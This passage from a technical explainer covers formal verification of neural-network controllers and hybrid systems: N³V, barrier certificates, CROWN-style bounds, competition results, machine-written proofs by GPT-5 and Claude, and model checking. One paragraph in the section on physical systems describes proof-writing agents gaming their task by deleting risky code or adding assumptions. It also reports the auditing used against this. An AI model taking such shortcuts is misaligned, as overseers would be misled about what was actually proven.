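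However, the condition contains $v^2$, and standard verifiers accept only linear constraints. N³V, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, approximates each curve with straight pieces, chosen so that no real violation is missed, and passes them to an existing verifier. The verifier may then report violations that result only from the approximation. N³V handles networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is linear around any reported violation, so an exact solver can test the original condition there with only the network's inputs as unknowns, of which there are two for the car.

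In a cruise control problem with a lead car at constant speed, N³V either proved the network safe or listed all the regions where it was unsafe, in 47 to 300 seconds depending on the network's size and the approximation used. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified, an aircraft collision-avoidance controller, has 270 ReLU units. In similar settings, earlier proofs for unlimited time covered networks with at most 30.

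Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, and they discovered only through verification that certain unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

They say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time. The requirement is strict. In the braking car example, when the remaining distance exactly equals the stopping distance, only full braking preserves the invariant, so a network that outputs −4.99 instead of −5 fails. A trained network is unlikely to output exactly −5, but a designer can cut off the output at −5 so that any lower value counts as full braking.

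Fulton and Platzer had taken the other approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and some errors could cause collisions. Their method, justified speculative control, lets the program experiment only with actions that a verified dL model permits. They tested it on cruise control. In the braking example, at 20 metres per second and 41 metres from the obstacle, full braking would be the only action allowed, since even coasting for one cycle requires 42 metres.

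This method works with networks of any size because, as Teuber and colleagues note, it treats the network as a black box and enforces safety at run time. Its weak point is that the proof applies only while the observed motion matches the model. If the motion departs from the model, the learner tries to get back to states that the model describes. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) acknowledges that no existing method of this kind gave formal guarantees once the assumptions about the environment failed. It proposes using several models and discarding those that observations contradict, which helps only if one of the remaining models is right.

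### Barrier certificates

Both methods start from an invariant that somebody already had. Control theorists often look for one in the form of a barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the system's state that meets three conditions:

$$B \le 0 \text{ in every starting state}, \qquad B > 0 \text{ in every unsafe state}, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} \le 0 \text{ as the system moves}.$$

If $B$ starts at or below zero and never rises, the system cannot reach a state where $B$ is positive. For a braking car, one such function is $B = v^2 - 2b(m-x)$, which stays constant during the motion and is positive wherever the car has passed the obstacle. The condition $B \le 0$ is the invariant from before.

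Checking a barrier certificate requires proving three inequalities, with no simulation, but finding a certificate can be hard. Counterexample-guided synthesis automates the search with two programs. A learner proposes a function, and a verifier looks for a state in which one of the inequalities fails. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to its data and proposes a new function.

A weight on a spring with friction makes a small example. Let $x$ be its distance from the resting position and $y$ its speed, with

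$$x' = y, \qquad y' = -2x - y.$$

Both values start between −0.5 and 0.5, and the weight must always stay less than 1 from its resting position. The learner looks for a certificate of the form $B = px^2 + y^2 - c$ by choosing $p$ and $c$.

It begins with $p=1$ and $c=0.75$. The first two conditions hold because $x^2+y^2$ is at most 0.5 at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe states. The verifier then finds the state $x=0.8$, $y=-0.4$, where $B$ rises at a rate of 0.32. For general $p$ the rate in that state is $0.96-0.64p$, so the learner can rule out every $p$ below 1.5.

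The learner tries $p=3$ and $c=2$. The verifier finds a violation at $x=0.8$, $y=0.4$, where $dB/dt = 0.64p-1.6$, so $p$ can be at most 2.5. The learner then takes the middle of the remaining range, $p=2$, with $c=1$. Now $dB/dt = -2y^2$, which is never positive, and the other two conditions also hold, which proves that the weight stays within bounds forever. The expression $2x^2+y^2$ is twice the energy of a unit weight on this spring.

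To find certificates for more complicated systems, researchers use a neural network as $B$. Training then adjusts the network's many weights, instead of the single number $p$, to remove the violations found so far. A poor learner can waste time but cannot produce a false proof, because a candidate $B$ is accepted only if it passes the verifier's check.

The verifier also limits the method. Teuber and colleagues reviewed attempts to use certificates for continuous-time systems controlled by a network. Some left out the verification, and the rest had verified only single-layer linear controllers because the general-purpose solvers they relied on scale badly. Teuber and colleagues suggest replacing those solvers with N³V but had not tried it.

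A language model can also replace the learner. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to guess invariants and sets of permitted actions, which Z3 or KeYmaera X then checked. After a failure, GPT-5 chose whether to attempt a harder proof or revise an earlier guess.

One problem was to find safe starting conditions for the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two variables. The loop found and verified an answer in 6.3 minutes, using 26 calls to GPT-5 that cost 70 cents. It solved four of five problems, each in under 42 minutes, and used up its ten-dollar budget on the other. Its results are formulas, which an engineer can read more easily than the weights of a neural certificate.

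### How much a prover does by itself

The theorem-proving category of ARCH-COMP measures automation by running the same problems in three modes. In scripted mode an expert has written out the main steps and the prover checks them. In hinted mode the model comes with known invariants but no further guidance, and in automatic mode the prover gets only the model and the claim. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues give the following numbers of problems that KeYmaera X proved in 2025 and 2026:

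| Category | Problems | Scripted | Hinted | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hybrid systems | 61 | 60 → 60 | 52 → 49 | 50 → 50 |
| Nonlinear continuous systems | 141 | 107 → 101 | 96 → 56 | 59 → 85 |
| Games against an adversary | 3 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Case studies | 8 | 8 → 8 | 6 → 5 | 5 → 5 |

The number of problems KeYmaera X proved automatically rose from 116 to 142 out of 213, with all of the gain in the nonlinear category. In hinted mode, the number of nonlinear proofs fell because of a change to the command-line interface, not because the prover became weaker. Earlier versions switched to full automation when a user's own proof steps failed, and the change removed this fallback. As a result, KeYmaera X proved fewer nonlinear problems with hints than without.

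The case studies, which cover train control, flight collision avoidance and robot collision avoidance, come closest to real engineering. Automation made no progress on them in 2026. All eight have proofs, which KeYmaera X checked in 9 seconds on average, not counting the time an expert spent writing the scripts. The one small problem that remained unproved even with a script requires the system to make progress.

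A second prover, HHLPy, needs more help from users, who must supply the invariants and the rule for each differential equation. It proved 103 of the 141 nonlinear problems. For most of the others, its developers had not found a suitable invariant. They also used it on a water tank whose valve opens and closes at two thresholds. No single invariant worked for the tank's differential equation, so they split the motion into three modes, one for each rate at which the level changes, and wrote invariants for each. HHLPy then generated more than 690 statements and proved them all automatically. This established that the level stays between 190 and 1100.

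KeYmaera X also took part in the 2026 category for nonlinear dynamics, alongside five other tools (Geretti et al., 2026). Most of the others compute reachable sets, which usually requires less expert help than theorem proving but covers only a limited period of time.

### Proofs written by language models

Kabra and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could replace the expert who writes the proof. They chose five problems that KeYmaera X cannot solve automatically. GPT-5 first writes an analysis of the problem, then proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarises the findings so far and uses that summary to try again. It solved all five problems with these summaries, but only two when given the full record of earlier attempts instead.

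Each problem got two sets of four parallel attempts, and each set stopped when it found a proof or had spent $12. The cheapest proof, about temperatures in a chemical reaction, took 17 minutes and cost $2. The most expensive proof came only in the second set, after a total of about two hours and $15.60. A proof that a power plant's coolant system can absorb enough heat without releasing too much coolant took 40 to 47 minutes and cost $6 to $7. The researchers report that a human expert had needed three days for that proof.

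The most expensive proof concerns a forest with $x$ prey and $y$ predators, whose numbers follow the Lotka–Volterra equations

$$x' = ax - bxy, \qquad y' = dxy - gy.$$

A forest department can add animals at unpredictable intervals and must keep two populations, $x$ and $y$, above a minimum forever. GPT-5's proof uses the point $x = g/d$, $y = a/b$, where both rates of change are zero. If the populations start at or below these values, the department adds enough animals to reach this point, and the populations stay there however long it waits for its next chance to add more. In the 2025 competition, tools for nonlinear dynamics had to analyze a related problem over only 3.64 units of time.

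The theorem is correct, but no forest department could use the strategy, because it requires exact and possibly fractional numbers of animals. If the department misses the equilibrium by even a little, the populations in this model circle around it forever and spend part of each cycle below it. The theorem allows the required minimum to be as high as the equilibrium, in which case any error violates the requirement. GPT-5 only had to prove that some winning strategy exists, and one that needs exact numbers is enough for that.

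In software, machine-written proofs have reached a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

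For comparison, verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about twenty person-years (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-QED*). However, the seL4 proof establishes much more, since it covers what the kernel does and not only that it avoids crashing.

Anthropic and Theorem did not need to write new specifications, because many open-source libraries already come with fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed random bytes to the library to see whether it crashes. A program turned each harness into a theorem that the harness exits normally, without a memory error or a failed check, for every input below 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, typically about 600,000 lines each, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. People can trust such a proof without reading it if they trust the checker, the statement of the theorem, and a model of the processor and the operating system. The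 proof attempts also exposed hundreds of bugs. Some of these appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, and random testing would probably have missed them.

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so a proof about it doesn't cover other uses of the library. In their example, a library reads data in pieces, and its harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. That sequence is provably free of crashes. But a program that legally reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block gets 16 bytes from beyond the end, because the code limits each read to the size of the whole block instead of the number of bytes left. They want agents to prove harnesses that allow every legal sequence of calls, and they expect those proofs to be considerably harder.

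### What carries over to physical systems

Using a reliable checker to verify the work of an unreliable writer also works for physical systems, as the KeYmaera X results show. Proofs about compiled code are directly useful for these systems too, because a controller is a program and its software can crash. The current proofs assume a single-threaded program on one type of processor, and many vehicle controllers don't fit that assumption. A cruise controller can also cause a collision with the car in front even if its software never faults.

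Proving that a car is safe requires a model of the car and the road. Software is easier to model accurately because manufacturers build processors to a written instruction set, so a formal model of that instruction set can be nearly exact. No standard specifies how a worn brake behaves on a wet road. The braking proof did not hold for a car with a half-second lag in its brakes, and a different proof from the same equations would have failed in the same way.

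Physical systems also have fewer ready-made specifications. Carmakers have test scenarios, and turning these into theorems would be the closest equivalent to what Anthropic and Theorem did. But Lim and colleagues' objection would apply equally. For example, a proof of the cruise control benchmark does not cover a lead car that brakes, speeds up and brakes again. The dL proof for the parked obstacle is more general in time and in its parameters, but it does not cover moving traffic either.

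Neural networks are also repaired differently. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the corrected version. A neural network has no faulty line to patch, so its developers have to retrain it, restrict its output or override it, and then check the result again.

When proofs take little effort to produce, it is also more important to control what a machine may change. An agent that can edit the program could make it trivially safe by removing any code that might crash, so Anthropic and Theorem penalised patches, logged them all and audited them. In a dL proof, an agent could take the equivalent shortcut by adding an assumption, such as a lower top speed or an impossible starting condition. Kabra and colleagues kept the claim fixed when GPT-5 wrote proofs, but in their synthesis experiments GPT-5 also had to work out the starting conditions. When they removed the initial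 planning step from those experiments, three of the five problems still ended with a verified solution, but one of those solutions was not what the user had asked for.

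## How can a neural network be verified, alone and in control of a machine?

Teuber and colleagues' method relies on a neural network verifier to show that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region. If no invariant is known for the whole system, a tool can instead track the car or aircraft forward in time, but it must then analyse the network again for every control period.

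### Bounding a network with two neurons

A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum $z$ through a simple nonlinear function. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

One of the two terms is always zero and the other is the size of $x$, so the largest possible output is 1.

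Interval arithmetic computes a range for each neuron separately. Both neurons output values between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on their sum is 2. This bound is sound but twice the true maximum. The sum could reach 2 only if $x$ were 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals don't record that both neurons have the same input.

Linear relaxation keeps that record by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

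$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Here $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so the two upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. When we add them, $x$ cancels and the bound is exactly 1.

The slope of each neuron's lower line can be chosen. If the two slopes are $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the lower bound is $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,x$. Equal slopes give a bound of 0, which is the true minimum, but slopes of 1 and 0 give a looser bound of −1.

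CROWN, a method from 2018, applies linear relaxation to deep networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of the weight that multiplies it. The output then lies between two linear functions of the network's inputs, and a linear function over a box is largest at a corner. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do fast. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the bounds. In the example, it would move towards equal slopes.

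### Exact answers, and why they can take so long

A ReLU is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is linear and standard methods can find its exact maximum. The example has four combinations. Two of them are possible only at $x=0$, and the other two give $y=x$ and $y=-x$, so the maximum is 1. But a network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ combinations, about $10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one.

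Reluplex, a solver that Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking most combinations of "on" and "off" neurons. It uses separate variables for each neuron's input and output and at first ignores the link between them, which leaves only linear constraints. If no solution satisfies these constraints and produces the violation, no counterexample exists, and Reluplex has ruled out every combination at once. If there is a solution, it usually gives some neurons the wrong output for their input. Reluplex repairs these one at a time and splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only when the repairs keep failing.

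Its first large test used networks of 300 neurons for aircraft collision avoidance. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition allows 116 seconds for each of the same problems.

Unlike reachability in hybrid systems, this problem is decidable, because the combinations are finite in number. It is also NP-complete: a proposed violation is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The hardness shows when we turn a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle 3-SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds, for example "A or not B or C". Give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and give this clause the neuron

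$$\text{ReLU}(x_B - x_A - x_C).$$

For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 if A is false, B is true and C is false, which is the only way to break the clause. Otherwise it outputs 0. The network's first output $y_1$ is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons' outputs, so it equals 1 only if every clause holds.

A second output $y_2$ rules out inputs between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, by summing $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ over all the variables. This expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle.

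The competition includes 100 networks of this kind, with one neuron per clause and two per variable. Half the puzzles have a solution. Because the organisers know the answers in advance, the networks also test the verifiers for bugs.

### Branch and bound

The most successful tools combine quick bounds with case distinctions. Consider a network that cuts off its output at ½, as a controller with limited commands might:

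$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Suppose the requirement is $y \le 0.6$. Linear relaxation uses the upper line $(x+1)/2$ for the first neuron and a lower line $\alpha(x-\tfrac12)$ for the second. The best slope is $\alpha=\tfrac12$, which gives an upper bound of 0.75 on $y$, too weak to prove the requirement even though it is true.

Splitting on the first neuron gives two cases. If it is off, $x$ is at most 0, the second neuron is off too, and $y=0$. If it is on, the first term is exactly $x$, and the lower line with $\alpha=1$ gives $y \le x-(x-\tfrac12)=\tfrac12$. Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof without a split on the second neuron.

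This procedure is called branch and bound: the tool splits another neuron or cuts the input range in two wherever the bound is still too weak, and drops a branch as soon as its bound suffices. β-CROWN uses the condition of each branch, such as $x \ge 0$, when it computes the bounds. In the worst case, a tool still has to check every combination of active and inactive neurons, but on many networks a small fraction is enough.

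The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, handles many branches in parallel on a graphics processor. Its developers write in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that a technique added that year discards the parts of a branch that cannot contain a violation. The technique cut the total running time by more than half on one set of stability proofs for controllers.

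### What network verifiers achieved in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of them (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also gave one incorrect result.

Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. However, when they do not know the answer in advance, they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

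The networks vary enormously in size. These are some of them, with the number of parameters (weights and constants) and the number of inputs that can vary:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
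| Distance estimates from generated images | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is large, but some of its benchmark problems let only a single pixel change. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain nonlinearities that are harder to bound than ReLU, so the transformer benchmark uses networks cut down to two or three layers, which label only about 60 percent of their test images correctly.

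Most image problems ask for local robustness, which gets around the lack of a formula for "pedestrian". Take an image $x_0$ that the network labels correctly as class $c$. If $f_j(x)$ is the network's score for class $j$, the requirement is

$$f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for every other class } j \text{ and every } x \text{ with } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ in every pixel value } i.$$

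With $\varepsilon = 1/255$, each value may go up or down by one brightness level. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, that already allows $3^{3072}$ images, or more than $10^{1465}$. One proof covers all of these images, but not a different photograph of the same object.

Another benchmark goes further by defining the set of images mathematically. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle ahead from the vehicle's distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image. Together they form a single network with five inputs, and the verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the input distance. "For all images" then means all images that the first network can generate from those inputs. The proof does not show whether a real camera would produce the same images.

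Network verifiers can also prove properties of a whole control system if somebody supplies a certificate. One benchmark combines a neural safety certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network, and the verifier checks the certificate's conditions throughout a bounded state space. The quadrotor benchmark does something similar for stability, but it replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so a proof applies only to that approximation of the quadrotor.

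SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much harder it is to find proofs than counterexamples. It first looks for a violation by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that worsens the output and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. If that fails, it tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. Part of the difference may be because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

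α,β-CROWN also won the year before, solving 2,575 problems on 16 regular benchmarks. The difference between the two totals does not measure progress because the benchmarks changed. Ladner and colleagues list a fixed set of benchmarks for comparing years as an idea for the future.

### Closing the loop

A proof that a cruise controller never commands more than a certain acceleration does not establish that the car keeps its distance. For that, a tool has to follow the controller and the plant together. Starting from the set of all permitted starting states, it repeats the same steps in every control period:

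1. Enclose all the commands that the network can give for states in the current set.
2. Advance the plant by one period under all of those commands, enclosing every moment along the way as well as the end.
3. Compare the enclosure with the forbidden states, and use the set at the end of the period as the next starting set.

For a requirement to reach a goal, the whole set has to lie inside the goal at some moment before the deadline.

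Errors accumulate in this process, and a system with a single state variable is enough to show how. Let the state $x$ change at rate $u$. Every half second the controller measures $x$ and then holds the command

$$u = \text{ReLU}(-x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$$

constant until the next measurement. This command equals $-x$, so $x$ halves in each period and the system settles at zero. Suppose $x$ starts between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic finds that $u$ also lies between −1 and 1. The next state is $x+\tfrac12u$, so its interval runs from −1.5 to 1.5. The computed set has grown although the true set has shrunk, because the interval for $u$ allows a start at $x=1$ with a command of +1, which the controller never gives there.

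A zonotope preserves part of the relation between state and command. It describes a set by a centre and a sum of terms, each multiplied by its own unknown $\epsilon_i$ between −1 and 1. The starting set is $x=\epsilon_1$. If we enclose each ReLU between two parallel lines of slope ½, the command becomes

$$u = -\epsilon_1 + \tfrac12\epsilon_2,$$

where $\epsilon_2$ stands for the error of the enclosure. The next state is then

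$$x + \tfrac12 u = \tfrac12\epsilon_1 + \tfrac14\epsilon_2,$$

which lies between −0.75 and 0.75. Since $\epsilon_1$ appears in both the state and the command, most of it cancels. Repeating the calculation gives these ranges:

| Control periods | True range | Intervals | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.75 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | ±0.56 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 | ±0.056 |

After ten periods, the zonotope is nearly sixty times too large, but it is still small enough to prove that $x$ ends up close to zero. The intervals do not rule out that the system is out of control. Even the zonotope gains an error term every period, and over a long run a tool has to merge some of these terms, which adds more error.

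The plant in this example moves in a straight line during each period. Most plants do not, and their equations need an enclosure too. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval that is sure to contain the rest. The acceleration of a pendulum, for instance, depends on the sine of its angle $\theta$. For angles between −0.5 and 0.5 radians,

$$\sin\theta = \theta - \frac{\theta^3}{6} + r, \qquad |r| \le 0.0003.$$

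Similarly, a tool can enclose the pendulum's position throughout a control period with a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus a small interval. Because the polynomial depends on the starting state, it also preserves the relation between position and speed.

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the same development in the tools. Early tools computed bounds on the network's outputs and passed them to a separate tool for the plant, often with large over-approximation errors. From 2019 on, researchers approximated the network by a polynomial in its inputs, which preserved the relation between state and command.

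The four tools in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition build on these ideas. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the unknowns $\epsilon_i$ can also be multiplied together, so the sets can have curved edges. CROWN-Reach inserts the linear bounds from CROWN into Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. immrax builds a larger system whose state describes a whole set of the original system's states, so one run of the larger system over-approximates all runs of the original. immrax also models the controller as reacting continuously instead of once per period, which can change the verdict.

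### Splitting the starting set

Smaller sets cause smaller errors, so a tool that fails on the full starting set can cut it into pieces and try to prove the requirement for each. In the example above, one cut at zero is enough. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first neuron is off and the second is on, so the network is exactly linear and the zonotope has no error term. The state never changes sign, so this holds in every later period. The other half works the same way, and together the two halves give the true range.

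The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of dimensions. One ARCH-COMP problem is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, described by twelve variables. Six of them start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the drone has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and be stable there within 5 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided three of the six ranges into eight parts each and a fourth range into two, which made 1,024 pieces. The controller acts 50 times in 5 seconds, so the tool had to enclose the network's output about 51,000 times. Dividing all six ranges into eight would have made 262,144 pieces.

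### Results on the twelve control problems

Sasaki and colleagues ran all four tools on the same 64-core server. The table gives the verdicts and times for some of the problems. A dash means the tool reported no result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.1 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | – | unknown |
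| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | – | falsified, 1.9 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown | verified, 67 s | – | verified, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified, 5.6 s | falsified, 1.2 s | – | falsified, 0.4 s |
| Navigation, standard training | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | – | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 33 s | verified, 7.6 s |

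No tool is best on every problem. CORA was a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but it could not settle the "less robust" double pendulum. CROWN-Reach verified that pendulum in about a minute after splitting the starting set into 225 pieces. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only when each of the six starting ranges was made a hundred times narrower, so its proof covers a trillionth of the original volume.

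Nobody has solved the docking problem. A spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below a limit that falls with the distance $d$ between them:

$$\text{speed} \le 0.2 + 0.002054\,d.$$

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this requirement, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The starting set probably adds to it. At the set's nearest corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. An enclosure that is 2 percent too large there contains forbidden states even if the spacecraft never exceeds the limit. JuliaReach completed a proof after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which leaves much more room below the limit at that corner.

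Frequent control also makes verification harder. The controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 periods in which errors can build up. CORA could verify this problem only from a smaller starting set.

CORA both searches for violations and tries to prove requirements. It runs random simulations first and attempts a proof for the whole starting set only if none of them breaks the requirement. Confirming a violating run with sound set methods takes little computation by comparison, because it starts from a single point instead of a large box, so the enclosure has little width to magnify. The twelve problems come in 23 versions, with different controllers or scenarios. CORA verified 14 of these, including the pole with its reduced starting set, falsified 7 and left 2 open.

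JuliaReach also uses sets to confirm its counterexamples, but its users choose the starting point. For the airplane, they started every variable at its highest permitted value, and the airplane violated its requirement within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds of flight. Many verifiers for single networks also search for a counterexample first, because finding one makes the computationally demanding proof attempt unnecessary.

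All of these networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers (the layers between input and output), while the other competition includes a network with 138 million parameters. The closed-loop tools have to enclose the network's outputs again in every period and for every piece of the starting set, and the error in each enclosure carries into the next. Closed-loop verification has also progressed slowly. The problems were the same as in 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed. The clearest improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40.

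### Training a network so that a proof succeeds

Developers can choose a network that is easier to verify, because many different networks perform the same task about equally well. The navigation task tests how much this helps. A robot starts near (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle between 1 and 2 on both axes, then be within half a unit of the origin on both axes after 6 seconds. Two controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The developers trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each training example is a single state. For the second, they replaced each state with a small set of states and adjusted the weights according to the whole set.

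CORA verified both controllers, but it needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard one and 2.3 seconds for the robustly trained one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the second. Both controllers are safe in this model, so the training affected only how easily the tools could prove it. A likely reason is that set-based training favours networks whose output varies little across nearby states, which leaves less error to carry into the next period.

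Training image classifiers to be robust reduces their accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six robustly trained classifiers to the 2026 network competition, after running the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network, which sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, was trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 in every pixel value. It labelled 83.5 percent of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0 percent. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 labelled 57.2 percent correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5 percent.

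A better network can also look worse because the verifier runs out of time. A wider version of the 2/255 network labelled more images correctly (85.4 percent), but the verifier proved it robust on only 60.3 percent of all images. The verifier timed out on 14.3 percent of the images, compared with 6.6 percent for the narrower network. If both networks were robust on every image that timed out, the wider one would be robust on 74.6 percent of the images and the narrower one on 72.6 percent. These results therefore don't show which network is more robust.

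A controller labelled "robust" still needs to be verified. The double pendulum, two rods joined end to end with a motor at each joint, has a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller. Three tools found that the "more robust" controller violates its requirement, and two of them verified the other. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the "more robust" controller has a stricter requirement. Both angles and both angular velocities start between 1.0 and 1.3. The "less robust" controller must keep them at or below 2 for one second, and the "more robust" one must keep them at or below 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Values that start at 1.3 can therefore rise by only 0.2 under the stricter requirement, compared with 0.7 under the other, and in JuliaReach's counterexample the pendulum exceeds the stricter limit within 18 control periods.

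## How do model checking and model-driven testing use a model of the system?

The closed-loop tools have to enclose infinitely many states, and their enclosures can grow too large to prove anything. If a model has only finitely many states, a program can visit every one of them instead. This approach is called model checking. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes it as checking a logical property against all possible executions of a model. The result is either a proof that the property holds for the model or a counterexample, which is a list of steps from a starting state to a violation.

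### Visiting every state

Suppose a delivery robot stands 5 metres from a wall. Every second, its controller chooses a speed of 0, 1 or 2 metres per second, and the robot moves at that speed until the next choice. While the wall is more than 2 metres away, the controller may keep the speed or raise it by 1. Once the wall is 2 metres away or less, the controller must lower the speed by 1 each second until the robot stops. The robot must never touch the wall.

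Each state is a pair (distance, speed), and the robot starts in (5, 0). The model checker lists the states that can follow the start, then the states that can follow those, and continues until it finds no new ones. The table shows the result for this controller and for a corrected one that brakes from 3 metres. States with speed 0 near the wall are missing from the first column because the robot stays there.

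| State | Next, braking from 2 m | Next, braking from 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (5, 0) or (4, 1) | (5, 0) or (4, 1) |
| (4, 1) | (3, 1) or (2, 2) | (3, 1) or (2, 2) |
| (3, 1) | (2, 1) or (1, 2) | (3, 0) |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | never reached |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1), the wall | never reached |

The first controller is unsafe, and the counterexample is (5, 0), (4, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2), (0, 1). The robot speeds up, keeps its speed for a second, speeds up again and then brakes too late. A person testing by hand would probably try having the robot speed up at every opportunity. That run is safe and ends 1 metre from the wall.

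With the corrected controller, the robot can reach only seven states, none of them at the wall. No step leads out of these seven states, so they form an invariant, and the proof covers runs of any length.

Model checkers can also refute liveness properties. "The robot eventually comes within 3 metres of the wall" is false here, because the controller may keep the speed at 0 forever. An endless run of a finite model must repeat states, so the checker looks for a loop in which the required event never happens. The loop from (5, 0) to itself is such a counterexample. Engineers who consider endless waiting unrealistic can add the assumption that the robot eventually sets off.

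### Clocks and probabilities

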